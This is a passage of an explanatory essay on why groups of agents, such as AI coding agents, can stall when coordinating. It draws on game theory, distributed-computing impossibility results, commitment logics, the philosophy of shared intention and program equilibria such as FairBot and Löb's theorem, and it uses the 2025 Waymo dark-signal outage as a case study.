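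A large enough group has an equilibrium in which nobody ever invests, because the others would follow too late for a first mover to recover its cost. Gale points out that equilibria with little or no delay also exist, but he found conditions under which prolonged delay is the only outcome in a broad class of equilibria. The group must be large, its members must see only how many others have invested, their timing must be slightly unreliable, and the first movers must lose money at the start. A single agent's move then has too little effect on the others to be worth the loss.

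Coding agents can read a message within seconds, but this may not protect them from this kind of delay if they don't trust the message. Gale suggests that investors who cannot observe each other well would have reason to make false announcements, so others might wait to see "bricks and mortar". If an agent trusts only a finished rewrite that passes its tests, its reaction time is as long as a rewrite takes.

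The delay also depends on when the revenue starts. If agents must invest one period before they earn anything, Gale's model has no equilibrium with delay, because the others can catch up before the first mover loses any revenue. Waiting can even help players coordinate. *Coordination via Delay* (Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger, 2020) studies games in which players can take the safe action at once or wait and then choose. A player who passes up the safe action signals an intention to take the better but riskier one later.

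### The volunteer's dilemma

Sometimes one agent can act for the whole group, but that agent ends up worse off than if another had acted. Suppose a broken test blocks ten coding agents. Any of them can repair it, which raises every agent's payoff by 10 but lowers the repairer's by 3. If several repair it, each loses the full 3 and nobody gains anything extra. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced this game and connected it to the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had described among bystanders.

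In this game, an agent becomes less willing to act as it grows more confident that the others will, whereas in a stag hunt it becomes more willing. The game has one equilibrium for each agent, in which that agent makes the repair and the others do not. But each agent prefers the equilibria in which another makes the repair, and identical agents have no way to tell which of them should make it.

If all the agents follow the same strategy, the only equilibrium is for each to act with a certain probability. Let n be the number of agents, b the benefit, c the cost and q the probability that an agent does not act. An agent that acts gets b − c. An agent that does not act gets b unless all n − 1 others also fail to act, so its expected payoff is b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). In equilibrium the two must be equal:

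b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), so qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b and q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that nobody acts is qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). For the broken test, c/b is 0.3.

| Agents | Chance that a given agent acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 9% |
| 4 | 33% | 20% |
| 10 | 13% | 26% |
| 100 | 1% | 30% |

Adding potential volunteers therefore makes the test more likely to stay broken. Each agent's expected payoff is 7 whatever the group's size, the same as if it made the repair itself. Holding out over the design of the new format is the same game with two agents, a benefit of 7 and a cost of 4. By the same formula, both agents wait at once about 33 per cent of the time.

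A random draw that names one volunteer would raise each agent's expected payoff in the group of ten to 9.7, because each would have to make the repair only one time in ten. Raub (2022), in *Conceptualizing ‘Cooperation’ and ‘Defection’ in the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, notes that the players can't use such a draw if they choose independently. They could instead all act with the probability that would be best if everyone used it, which Diekmann calls the superrational solution. With ten agents, each would then act 32 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody acts would fall to 2 per cent. But this isn't an equilibrium, because an agent that expects the others to do this does better by not acting.

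The formula poorly predicts what people do in large groups. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but that groups with no volunteer became rarer, contrary to the formula. They explain this with a model that adds random noise to people's choices. When each person's equilibrium chance of acting is only a few per cent, a little noise in a large group is enough to produce a volunteer. *Yes, I’ll do it* (2019), an experiment with groups of 3 to about 100 people who played only once, found no steady relation between group size and volunteering.

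If agents can keep watching each other, the game becomes a war of attrition, in which everyone waits for someone else to give in. Gale notes that more players mean less delay in that game, the opposite of his result for investors.

### The two generals

Suppose both agents have finished their rewrites and only need to switch them on. The program breaks if only one does, and messages between the agents sometimes get lost. The first agent proposes switching at noon on Friday. It can't safely switch until it knows the proposal arrived, so the second agent confirms. But the second agent can't safely switch until it knows the confirmation arrived, so that message needs a confirmation too, and so on.

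Computer scientists tell this as a story about two generals on separate hills, who will lose unless they attack together and whose messengers may be captured. *Common knowledge revisited* credits the problem to Gray in 1978. No protocol can guarantee that the generals never attack alone, never attack if no message gets through, and still attack on some occasions. The proof is short:

1. Suppose there is such a protocol. Of all the runs in which both generals attack, take one with the fewest delivered messages.
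2. The general who sent the last delivered message never learns that it arrived. If it and everything after it had got lost, this general would have seen exactly the same things, and would still have attacked.
3. The other general must then attack too, since the protocol never lets one attack alone.
4. So both attack in a run with one delivered message fewer, which contradicts the first step. If the run had no delivered messages to begin with, the generals attack without any communication, which the protocol also forbids.

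In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) proved that the generals can attack only if the attack is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. They also proved that messages cannot create common knowledge if their delivery is not guaranteed. Each confirmation adds only one of the infinitely many levels of knowledge required.

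Their paper also uses a puzzle about muddy children to show why these links matter. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each sees only the other's. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which both already know. He then asks each child whether she can prove that she is muddy, and both say no. Each now reasons that if her own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and said yes. When he asks again, both say yes. Without the announcement, neither child could be sure that the other knew there was any mud, and telling each child privately would not have helped.

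A shared log can achieve what private messages between the two agents cannot, provided each is certain the other has read it. Halpern and Moses note that the different levels of knowledge coincide for processors that get their knowledge from one common memory.

### The e-mail game

The generals must never attack alone, but most agents can accept a small risk of acting alone. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that even a very small chance of losing messages can prevent coordination. To adapt his game to the interface example, suppose the new format needs a software library that is ready half the time, and only the first agent can check whether it is ready. If the library isn't ready, a rewrite is worth 0 whatever the partner does. If it is, the usual payoffs apply, except that patching is worth 6.

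When the library is ready, the first agent's computer automatically sends a message to the second agent's computer, which sends back a confirmation. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message gets lost. If one message in a hundred gets lost, an exchange lasts about a hundred messages on average.

A second agent that has received nothing concludes that the library is probably not ready, so it patches. A first agent that sent a message and heard nothing back knows that either the message or the reply got lost. The message is slightly more likely to be the one lost, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. The chance that the second agent knows the library is ready is therefore just under one half. That makes a rewrite worth less than 5, so the first agent patches as well. A second agent that received one message and heard nothing after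 its reply is in the same position, because the first agent patches if the reply got lost. The argument repeats at every step, so the agents patch even after fifty confirmations. Rubinstein called the example paradoxical.

*Faulty Communication* found that the result also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players. But the result depends on the threshold. If patching is worth 3, a chance just under one half is well above what the first agent needs, so there is an equilibrium in which it rewrites whenever the library is ready and the second agent rewrites as soon as it hears. As in the previous models with noise, the better outcome is threatened only when it is not risk-dominant.

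### Acting without certainty

When the e-mail exchange stops, one agent is always left with roughly even odds that its last message arrived. *Coordination in an email game without “almost common knowledge”* (2003) avoids this with a mediator that informs both agents in the same way. Suppose the mediator sends each agent one message, and each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. An agent that receives its message is 99 per cent sure that its partner has received one too. This is far above the threshold of 0.6, so both can rewrite without exchanging confirmations.

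*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) gives the general condition. A fact is a common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. The mediator creates common belief at a level of 0.99, while the e-mail exchange never creates it at a level above one half, however long it runs. A level above their threshold is enough for agents in a stag hunt, so more confirmations help only if they raise the weakest belief in the chain.

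An agreed default removes the need for messages. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the two generals problem assumes the generals have no initial plan to attack. If both coding agents start with the instruction to switch at noon on Friday, they can do so. The problem returns if one of them needs to postpone, because cancelling a plan over an unreliable channel is as hard as making one. The system's designer can still choose whether a lost message leads to switching too early or waiting too long.

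Agents can also relax the requirement to act simultaneously. Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge, often attainable in practice, that are enough for agents to act within a fixed time of each other, or for all of them to act eventually. If messages always arrive within an hour and both halves of the program accept either format for that hour, the agents can switch at different times without breaking the program.

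### Slow or crashed

Agreement can be impossible to guarantee even when every message eventually arrives. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves this for a group of programs that must all settle on one value, such as format X or format Y. If one program may crash and there is no limit on how long a message or a step can take, no protocol without random choices can guarantee both that the programs never settle on different values and that all those still running eventually settle.

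The programs in a group cannot tell whether one of them has crashed or is only slow. If the others wait for a program that has stopped responding, they may wait forever. If they go ahead without it, it may only have been slow and may already have chosen the other value. The proof shows that the group can start in a position where both values are still possible, and that an unlucky order of events can keep both possible forever.

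The theorem rules out a guarantee that the group will reach a decision, but it doesn't show how often a group will fail. A protocol can preserve safety in every case and reach a decision in nearly all of them. Programs that can choose at random can finish with probability 1. Time limits also help if they eventually become reliable enough to tell crashed programs from working ones. The theorem also doesn't explain why language-model agents sometimes fail to agree when they talk in fixed rounds and none of them crashes.

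### Waymo's cars at the dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's self-driving cars blocked streets, some stopped in the middle of intersections, until the company suspended its service. To a bystander, the cars could easily have looked as if they were each waiting for another to go first. A dark signal counts as a four-way stop, where the order of arrival decides who goes, and cars that arrive together can all end up yielding to each other.

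Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives a different explanation. It says the cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but occasionally request a confirmation check before they proceed. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, a human provides this check. The outage caused a spike in requests, which created a backlog and slowed responses. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and does not mention cars waiting for each other.

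If this is right, the stopped cars were delayed, not deadlocked. Each needed confirmation from a remote worker, and the workers were busy rather than waiting for the cars. The cars still slowed each other down, since every request lengthened the queue. One test is to give a single car its confirmation. If it drives off, it was waiting for the confirmation, but if it stays until another car moves, the cars were waiting for each other.

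Waymo was explaining a problem its own cars caused, and it did not report how many of the stops were due to the backlog. Some cars may also have been waiting for other cars to move. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could have required moving particular cars first. A blocked car would stay where it was even after receiving its confirmation. The commentary suggested that moving cars in the right order is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

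Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution during early deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. In line with its diagnosis, it is now giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests, but it would not settle which of four cars that arrive together should go first.

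## Promises of the form "I will if you will"

An agent that is unwilling to risk going first can promise to go second, for example by saying "I will rewrite my side of the interface if you rewrite yours." This sounds like progress because it seems to remove the other agent's risk.

If both agents promise "I will rewrite if you will", they keep their word if both rewrite or if neither does. The promises rule out a lone rewrite, which the agents feared, but they still allow a stall in which neither rewrites.

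The same promise can guarantee even less in a larger group. When three agents each promise to rewrite if both others do, one can rewrite alone without anyone breaking a promise, because each of the other two has only one partner that rewrote. Five of the eight possible outcomes are consistent with all three promises. The promises are stricter when they form a chain, with the first agent's promise depending on the second agent, the second's on the third and the third's on the first. In that case, either all three rewrite or none does.

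### Three readings of "if"

The word "if" can stand for three different conditions:

- *After you have acted.* The agent owes its rewrite once its partner has finished one. When both agents promise this, each waits for the other, and neither owes anything in the meantime.
- *If you will act.* The agent owes its rewrite if its partner rewrites at any time, earlier or later. "Both rewrite" and "neither rewrites" both fit the promises, which do nothing to decide between them.
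- *If you have promised.* The agent owes its rewrite as soon as its partner has made the matching promise. Once both have promised, both owe a rewrite, and doing nothing breaks both promises.

"If you have promised" is the only condition that makes a pair of promises binding on both agents. The risk is that an agent must still do its rewrite even if its partner promises and then does nothing.

With the other two wordings, an agent can end the stall by rewriting before it has to, because its partner must then rewrite in return. This fails if the agent's own promise includes "and not before". In the interface example, rewriting early is worth doing if the partner is more than 30 per cent likely to keep its word. So two agents with crossed promises stall if each thinks the other is less likely than that to keep its word, or if neither ever does more than it has promised. Software that does only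 what its commitments require would stall for the second reason.

### The customer and the merchant

Yolum and Singh (2007), in *Enacting Protocols by Commitment Concession*, studied this problem in software agents that trade. Their agents follow a commitment protocol, which defines what each message commits an agent to but leaves the agent to decide which messages to send. There are two kinds of commitment:

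- A base-level commitment, C(x, y, p), means that agent x owes it to agent y to bring about p.
- A conditional commitment, CC(x, y, p, q), means that x will owe y the result q once p holds. When p comes true, it turns into the base-level commitment C(x, y, q).

In the main example, a customer values paying at −10 and receiving the goods at +11. The merchant values the payment at +10 and sending the goods at −9. Each would gain 1 from the trade.

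| | Merchant sends the goods | Merchant keeps the goods |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer pays** | 1, 1 | −10, 10 |
| **Customer keeps the money** | 11, −9 | 0, 0 |

(The first number in each cell goes to the customer.)

These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to solve than the stag hunt between the two coding agents. In the stag hunt, one agent's finished rewrite gave its partner a reason to follow, but a merchant that already has the money gets 10 by keeping the goods and only 1 by sending them. The customer would need to be at least 91 per cent sure of delivery to pay first, and the merchant would need to be 90 per cent sure of payment to send the goods first.

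As a natural precaution, the merchant may promise to deliver the goods if the customer pays, and the customer may promise to pay if the merchant delivers. Yolum and Singh point out that in a naive implementation each then waits for the other, and the trade deadlocks.

Each agent gets into this position by choosing sensibly. The customer can choose among three promises. If it promises to pay once the goods arrive, it owes nothing until it has them. If it promises to pay in return for the merchant's commitment to deliver, it may owe money for goods that never arrive. If it promises to pay unconditionally, it gets nothing in return. Yolum and Singh conclude that the customer is best off promising to pay on arrival. By the same reasoning, the merchant should promise to deliver on payment, and these two promises together deadlock.

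### Conceding a little at a time

Yolum and Singh's remedy adapts monotonic concession, a bargaining method in which each side repeatedly improves its offer. The agents start with weak promises and take turns replacing them with stronger ones. In an example with simpler numbers, each agent values what it receives at 2 and what it gives at −1. An outright promise counts for half as much as the deed, and a conditional promise for a quarter.

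| Move | Rule | Customer's value | Merchant's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer promises to pay if the goods arrive | Create | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Merchant promises to deliver if the customer pays | Challenge | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Merchant promises outright to deliver | Complement | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Customer promises outright to pay | Ponens | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Merchant delivers | Discharge | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
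| Customer pays | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A sixth rule, "accept", is a shortcut that lets the merchant answer the customer's conditional promise with an unconditional one, so the two never have crossed promises. Every move lowers the value of the agent that makes it and raises the other's by more, so the total keeps rising. No single move lowers an agent's value by more than 0.5, whereas a merchant that delivered at the start, with no promises on either side, would fall straight to −1.

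Yolum and Singh prove that the agents always complete the trade if each applies one of the six rules at every move. The proof assumes that both would gain from the trade, that they move one at a time and that messages arrive without delay. Conceding at every move is the demanding condition, because the rules permit concessions without requiring them. An agent concedes only if the possible loss is within its tolerance for risk. Yolum and Singh accept that two agents that distrust each other would still deadlock, since each would answer a conditional promise with one of its own and go no further.

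The values in the table assume considerable trust. If the merchant gave the customer's promises no weight, its value after delivering would be −1, the same as if the customer had promised nothing. When the promises cross midway through the process, both agents are at 0.25. Whichever concedes drops to 0 and raises the other to 0.75, so each has a reason to hold out for the other to concede. Taking turns determines which agent should move next but doesn't ensure that it will. At the end, a customer that has the goods would lose 0.5 by paying for them. Concession reduces the risks along the way, but the last agent to act still needs some other reason to keep its promise.

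### A logic in which crossed promises take effect

If the trouble lies in the word "if", another solution is to change what it means. In ordinary logic, "A if B" and "B if A" don't imply that A or B is true, because both statements also hold when A and B are both false. Bartoletti and Zunino (2010), in *Primitives for Contract-based Synchronization*, use a logic with a second kind of "if", called contractual implication and written ↠. If A stands for the first agent's rewrite and B for the second's, this is a theorem:

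(B ↠ A) ∧ (A ↠ B) → (A ∧ B)

In words, if each agent contractually promises its rewrite in exchange for the other's, both rewrites follow.

The difference lies in how one may prove the condition. To get A from an ordinary "A if B", one must first prove B without any help from A. To get A from the contractual promise B ↠ A, one may assume A while proving B. Bartoletti, Cimoli and colleagues (2013), in *Contract agreements via logic*, state this as a rule of deduction, and with it the proof of the theorem is short:

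1. Assume for the moment that the first agent rewrites.
2. The second agent has promised its rewrite in exchange for the first's, so the second agent rewrites too.
3. The second agent's rewrite is the condition in the first agent's promise. That condition therefore holds if the first agent rewrites, and for a contractual promise this is enough. The first agent must rewrite, and the assumption is no longer necessary.
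4. The same steps with the agents exchanged show that the second agent must rewrite.

Under one of the axioms, p follows from p ↠ p, so an agent that contractually promises to rewrite if it rewrites has promised to rewrite. With an ordinary "if", it would have promised nothing. The theorem therefore reflects a decision about what crossed promises should oblige agents to do, and doesn't predict that they will do it.

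Bartoletti and Zunino illustrate the logic with three children. Alice has a toy airplane, Bob a bike and Carl a toy car, and each promises to lend their toy if the other two promise to lend theirs. As contractual promises, these imply that all three children lend their toys, whereas ordinary conditionals would also hold if no one lent anything.

Sometimes only one child has to make this kind of promise. *An event-based model for contracts* (Bartoletti, Cimoli and colleagues, 2013) describes a variation in which Alice lends her airplane only after she gets the bike, and Bob lends his bike only after he gets the car. Carl lends his car on the promise that he will eventually get to play with both other toys. So the car changes hands first, then the bike, then the airplane. If Carl also insisted on getting the other toys first, nobody would lend anything.

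Sometimes one such participant is too few. *Contract agreements via logic* describes shy guests at a wedding who stand in a grid, each willing to dance if at least two neighbours do. Some wait until they see two neighbours dancing, while others need only a guarantee that two will. If two guests who need only the guarantee stand next to the same person, everyone ends up dancing, even in a room of a hundred. Otherwise nobody does.

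### Agreement against protection

Why would anyone insist on waiting, if a different promise gets everyone what they want? Bartoletti, Cimoli and Zunino, in *A Theory of Agreements and Protection*, answer this by treating promises as moves in a game. A participant who fails to do something it owes is culpable. They then define two properties that one would like a set of contracts to have:

- The contracts admit an *agreement* if each participant has a strategy that, whatever the others do, either gets it what it wants or leaves somebody else culpable.
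- A contract *protects* the participant who offers it if that participant can always avoid a loss, whatever contracts the others bring.

A contract must protect the person who makes it even against someone who has promised nothing. In one model, participants give their contracts to a broker, who looks for contracts that fit together. If Alice promises her airplane unconditionally, a dishonest broker can pair her with Mallory, whose contract lets her take the airplane and give nothing in return. Alice then loses her airplane and has nobody to blame, because Mallory has broken no promise.

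They prove that, for a broad class of contracts, agreement and full protection are incompatible. The result applies when promises fall due only after the other side has acted, when the participants want exactly what the others have to offer, and when the exchange is finite. In any exchange that ends well for everyone, somebody must complete their part first, before receiving everything they asked for. A partner that had promised nothing more could stop there. A contract that protects its owner must therefore never require its owner to finish first, so if every participant has such a contract, no one is required to finish first.

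Bartoletti, Cimoli and Pinna (2012), in *Lending Petri nets and contracts*, compare this to fair exchange, which is known to be impossible without a trusted third party. Agents that avoid all risk of exploitation by promising to act only after others have acted must therefore accept a stall. Better planning does not help, because any promise that guarantees a start lets others exploit whoever starts.

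Exchanges that never end are an exception, because two participants can take turns forever, each giving one item after receiving one, without either completing its part before the other. A finite exchange can come close to this if the agents divide it into small pieces. The interface in the minimum-effort game had twenty types of message. If the two agents take turns converting one type each, the agent that is ahead risks 0.15 at a time, which for most purposes is much better than risking 3 on a complete rewrite. The theorem still applies, because its only payoffs are success, failure and a tie, and a loss of 0.15 counts as a failure.

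Dividing a purchase into instalments works less well. A merchant that has received the last instalment gains by keeping the last of the goods. A customer that foresees this will not pay that instalment, so the merchant has no reason to send the previous batch of goods. The same reasoning applies to each earlier exchange, back to the first. The coding agents don't have this problem, because each of them gains 0.35 by catching up.

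### Acting on credit

To get both properties, Bartoletti and colleagues let an agent act on credit, which means it can act before the condition in its promise holds if others have promised to fulfil that condition. This is the "if you have promised" reading. The agent might still get nothing, but only if its partner breaks a promise.

For two agents, the possibilities in *Contract agreements via logic* are these:

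| First agent will rewrite | Second agent will rewrite | Do both owe a rewrite in the end? | Who lacks protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditionally | After the first has | Yes, the first agent starts | The first agent |
| After the second has | After the first has | No | Nobody |
| If the second promises to | After the first has | Yes, the first agent starts | Nobody |
| If the second promises to | If the first promises to | Yes, in either order | Nobody |

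Credit is safe only if the other agent cannot keep its promise without honoring the credit. If the second agent has promised that, once the first starts, it will either rewrite or file a report explaining why it can't, it could keep its word by filing the report, and the first agent would have rewritten for nothing. Bartoletti and colleagues call an act prudent if the others must either honor the credit or break their word. In their model, an agent owes an act on credit only if the act is prudent.

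Credit restores both agreement and protection if no combination of deals gives away another deal's goods. Bartoletti and colleagues give an example that amounts to a seller with three items, who offers them in pairs at a different price for each pair. A buyer who pays for two of the pairs gets all three items, and so gets the third pair without paying its price. They show that no contract can give this seller both agreement and protection.

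*Lending Petri nets and contracts* represents credit by letting an agent take a token that is not there yet, which leaves a balance of −1. Everyone has kept their promises only when no balance is below zero. Threshold pledges, in which people commit to contribute if enough others do, also make one promise depend on others.

These promises depend on a judge to enforce them. Bartoletti and colleagues count a participant as a winner if it kept its word and got nothing in return, provided somebody else is culpable, but blame is useful only if it leads to compensation or punishment. They note that the theory does not assume that Bob's mother will lend the bike if Bob refuses. In the purchase example, a judge who could recover the customer's money in nine cases out of ten would lower the trust the customer needs from 91 per cent to 50 per cent. A merchant that has received the money saves 9 by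 not delivering, so the expected penalty must exceed 9 for delivery to be the better choice. If the judge catches half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed 18.

The judge must also tell a broken promise from a late one. In these models, a participant is culpable if it never does what it owes, but no finite record can show that something will never happen. In practice, a promise therefore needs a deadline. *An event-based model for contracts* leaves deadlines as a possible extension. The agents also need reliable evidence of who promised what. If the only copy of the second agent's promise is in a message that may have been lost, the agents face the two generals' problem again, so a shared record of promises is a better basis for credit.

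### Do two conditional intentions make a joint one?

Philosophers arrived at the same form of promise by asking what it is for two people to intend something together. *How To Share An Intention* (Velleman, 1997) starts from the idea that an intention settles a question that is up to the person who has it. Two people are about to lift a heavy sofa. If one of them has already settled that "we" will lift it, the other has nothing left to settle. If each settles only whether to lift their own end, neither has settled whether the sofa will leave the floor. It seems that they would have to make a single decision together, and it is puzzling how two minds could do that.

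Velleman takes his solution from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who suggested that each person expresses a conditional commitment, on the understanding that nobody is committed until everybody has expressed one. He notes that "I will if you will" seems unable to get anything started, because each person's action appears to depend on the other's. On Gilbert's reading, each person's action depends only on the other's commitment, so the sentence means something like "I'm willing if you're willing".

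If one person says "I'll go for a walk if you will" and the other answers "Then I will", each has expressed the willingness the other asked for. Velleman thinks this explains why replying "Well, I will if you will" would sound uncooperative, since the first speaker has already met that condition. Neither person wants to have said something false, so both go for the walk. He concludes that the two remarks together form one intention, which literally belongs to both of them.

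This is close to acting on credit, except that an aversion to having spoken falsely takes the place of the judge. Someone without that aversion can say "Then I will" and stay at home. A learned agent may not have it unless its training produced it, so experiments are needed to find out whether the agent's promises affect what it does later.

Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, explains shared intention in terms of each person's intention about what "we" will do. Velleman had objected that each of two such intentions would settle the whole question, leaving nothing for the other to settle. Bratman replied that both people can have such intentions if each holds theirs on condition that the other does too, and Velleman conceded in a footnote that this refuted his objection. The two accounts are compatible on this point because both rely on attitudes that depend on each other.

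Gilbert later disavowed the idea Velleman had taken from her. In her more recent account, she argues that people share an intention only when they are jointly committed to intend something as a body, and she contrasts this with accounts built on personal intentions. According to Bratman (2008), she treats joint commitment as something that cannot be reduced to anything simpler. If she is right, no set of separate conditional intentions adds up to a shared one. Two agents might still escape a stall without sharing an intention in her sense, as long as each does what it promised.

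Velleman's account may seem circular, because two people who jointly produce a statement are already acting together, and that would seem to require a shared intention to produce it. He replies that separate aims are enough. One person aims to start a statement and leave the other to finish it, and the other aims to finish it.

A second circularity is harder to resolve. Each person intends to go for the walk on condition that the other "intends likewise". But what counts as intending likewise depends on what the first person intends, which depends on what the second intends, so neither intention seems to have a definite content. In work on the prisoner's dilemma, some philosophers had proposed that the two intentions match if their wording is the same. Velleman rejects this because the other person might use "will" to mean "won't". He answers that the two intentions are alike because they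 have exactly the same gap in their content, and that this likeness is enough to meet the condition in each.

Comparing the wording is more reliable for computer programs. Two programs with the same code, run in the same way on the same input, do the same thing unless they choose at random. An agent that can read its partner's code can therefore check whether it matches its own before acting.

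## Agents that can read each other's programs

If a program decides whether an agent rewrites its side of the interface, the agent's partner can read that program beforehand. People have nothing comparable to show. In episode *49* (Filan, 2026) of the podcast AXRP, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld says that he may have a vague model of how another person's brain works, but he can't run it. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) notes that people rely instead on tone of voice and facial expression, and on costlier devices such as contracts, treaties and audits. A program can itself be a conditional commitment, and no judge has to enforce it as long as the agent runs the program it shows.

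In what game theorists call a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program receives the other's text as input and returns an action. A program equilibrium (Tennenholtz, 2004) is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) proves that every equilibrium of the original game in which players don't randomize can also occur in equilibrium in the program game, because players can submit programs that ignore their input. Two agents that always patch are therefore still in equilibrium, so they can stall even when they can read each other's programs.

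### Two programs that simulate each other

An obvious program is "run my partner's program on mine, and rewrite if it rewrites". This works against a partner that always rewrites or always patches. But if both agents submit it, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without ever returning an answer. Each program waits for an answer that only the other can supply, so this is a deadlock in the strict sense, although from outside it looks more like a livelock because the processors stay busy.

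With a time limit, the programs stop waiting, but the agents may still fail to rewrite. Suppose each program simulates its partner for up to a minute, then gives up and patches. The simulated partner also has a minute to use up, so the outer program runs out of time first, and both agents patch. If the programs instead rewrote when time ran out, both would rewrite, but any partner with a slow enough program could then get a rewrite without doing one itself.

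### Identical programs

Tennenholtz's program compares its partner's program with its own, without simulating it. It rewrites if the two are identical and patches otherwise. If both agents submit this program, both rewrite and get 10 each. An agent that submits anything else gets at most 3, because its partner patches. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call the program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) and trace the idea to work by McAfee and Howard in the 1980s.

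CliqueBot can achieve cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. In Oesterheld's version, each player either keeps 1 for itself or gives the other 3. Two copies of CliqueBot both give, so each gets 3. A player that submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1.

The weakness is that the programs must match exactly. An extra space breaks the match, and so does writing the same rule in a different order, such as "if the programs differ, patch, otherwise rewrite". Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A list of approved programs helps only with the ones its author thought of. Two teams could agree on the exact text beforehand, but they would then have already done much of the coordination the program was meant to provide.

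### Joining on proof

FairBot, an alternative from Barasz and colleagues, chooses based on what its partner's program does rather than how the program is written. In the interface example, FairBot rewrites if it finds a proof that its partner rewrites when facing FairBot, and otherwise patches.

If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never rewrites alone. It therefore gets at least 3 against any partner and 10 against some, while an agent that always patches gets exactly 3. Ignoring the computation needed to search for proofs, FairBot is worth submitting however unlikely the partner is to join, even if that probability is below the 0.3 threshold.

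The outcome is less clear when two FairBots meet. Each rewrites only if it can prove that the other will, so the reasoning is circular, and it seems just as consistent for both to patch. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that they both rewrite.

The theorem concerns Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A number can encode a proof, so arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. Let □φ mean "Peano arithmetic has a proof of φ". Löb's theorem is:

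If Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

One might expect it to prove □φ → φ for every φ, since this only says that φ is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway. The proof uses a sentence ψ that means "if this sentence is provable, then φ":

1. Suppose ψ is provable. Arithmetic can check the proof, so it can also prove that ψ is provable. Together with what ψ means, this gives a proof of φ.
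2. By assumption, φ holds if it is provable. So if ψ is provable, then φ.
3. That is exactly what ψ means, and arithmetic can carry out the first two steps itself. It has therefore proved ψ.
4. Since ψ is provable, φ follows by step 2.

For the two FairBots, let A mean "the first agent rewrites" and B "the second agent rewrites". Barasz and colleagues prove that both rewrite in five lines, each of which is a theorem of Peano arithmetic:

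1. (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A). This follows from the programs' definitions, since each rewrites if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). If both proofs exist, both agents rewrite.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). From a proof that both rewrite, one can extract a proof that each does.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This combines lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B. This is Löb's theorem, with "both agents rewrite" as φ.

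Line 1 resembles the crossed promises "A if B" and "B if A", which obliged nobody to start. Here each FairBot acts on a proof that its partner will act, so neither has to see the other go first. Bartoletti and Zunino's contractual "if" gave the same conclusion through a rule about what agents owe each other, whereas this is a theorem about what the programs do.

The result depends on which proof the programs search for. Suppose both agents use a rule that sounds more trusting, "rewrite unless there is a proof that my partner patches". If A and B now stand for patching, the same five lines apply, and both agents patch.

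FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use a different proof system. In a prisoner's dilemma it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would pay more. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. The coding agents don't need this refinement, since rewriting is the best reply to a partner that always rewrites.

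### How long must the search be?

The original FairBot can search forever when no proof exists. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a version that always finishes because it considers only proofs up to a length k. Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which implies that two copies of this version cooperate once k is large enough. This was not obvious, because proofs about proofs might have become too long for the limit.

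How large the search limit k must be is an open question. Levine asks for an explicit threshold in a specific proof system, and suggests starting with a table of the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate. Below the threshold, two FairBots with the same limit both patch, although both would have rewritten if they had searched longer. Duclaux and colleagues have written the theory in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Where an outcome depends on an unsettled question about proof length, they state that dependence in the theorem.

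### Simulation that ends

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) returns to simulation but adds a small probability ε that the program cooperates without simulating. Otherwise, the program simulates its partner playing against it and copies the partner's action.

When two copies meet, each run in the chain of simulations has a chance ε of ending the chain. The chance that the chain is still going after n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The expected number of runs, including the first, is 1/ε, or 20 if ε is 0.05. At that value, fewer than one chain in 150 goes beyond 100 runs. The innermost program joins outright, the program that simulated it copies that choice, and so on back to the first run. Both agents therefore rewrite every time, not just in a fraction ε of cases.

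Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the simulations take the place of earlier rounds.

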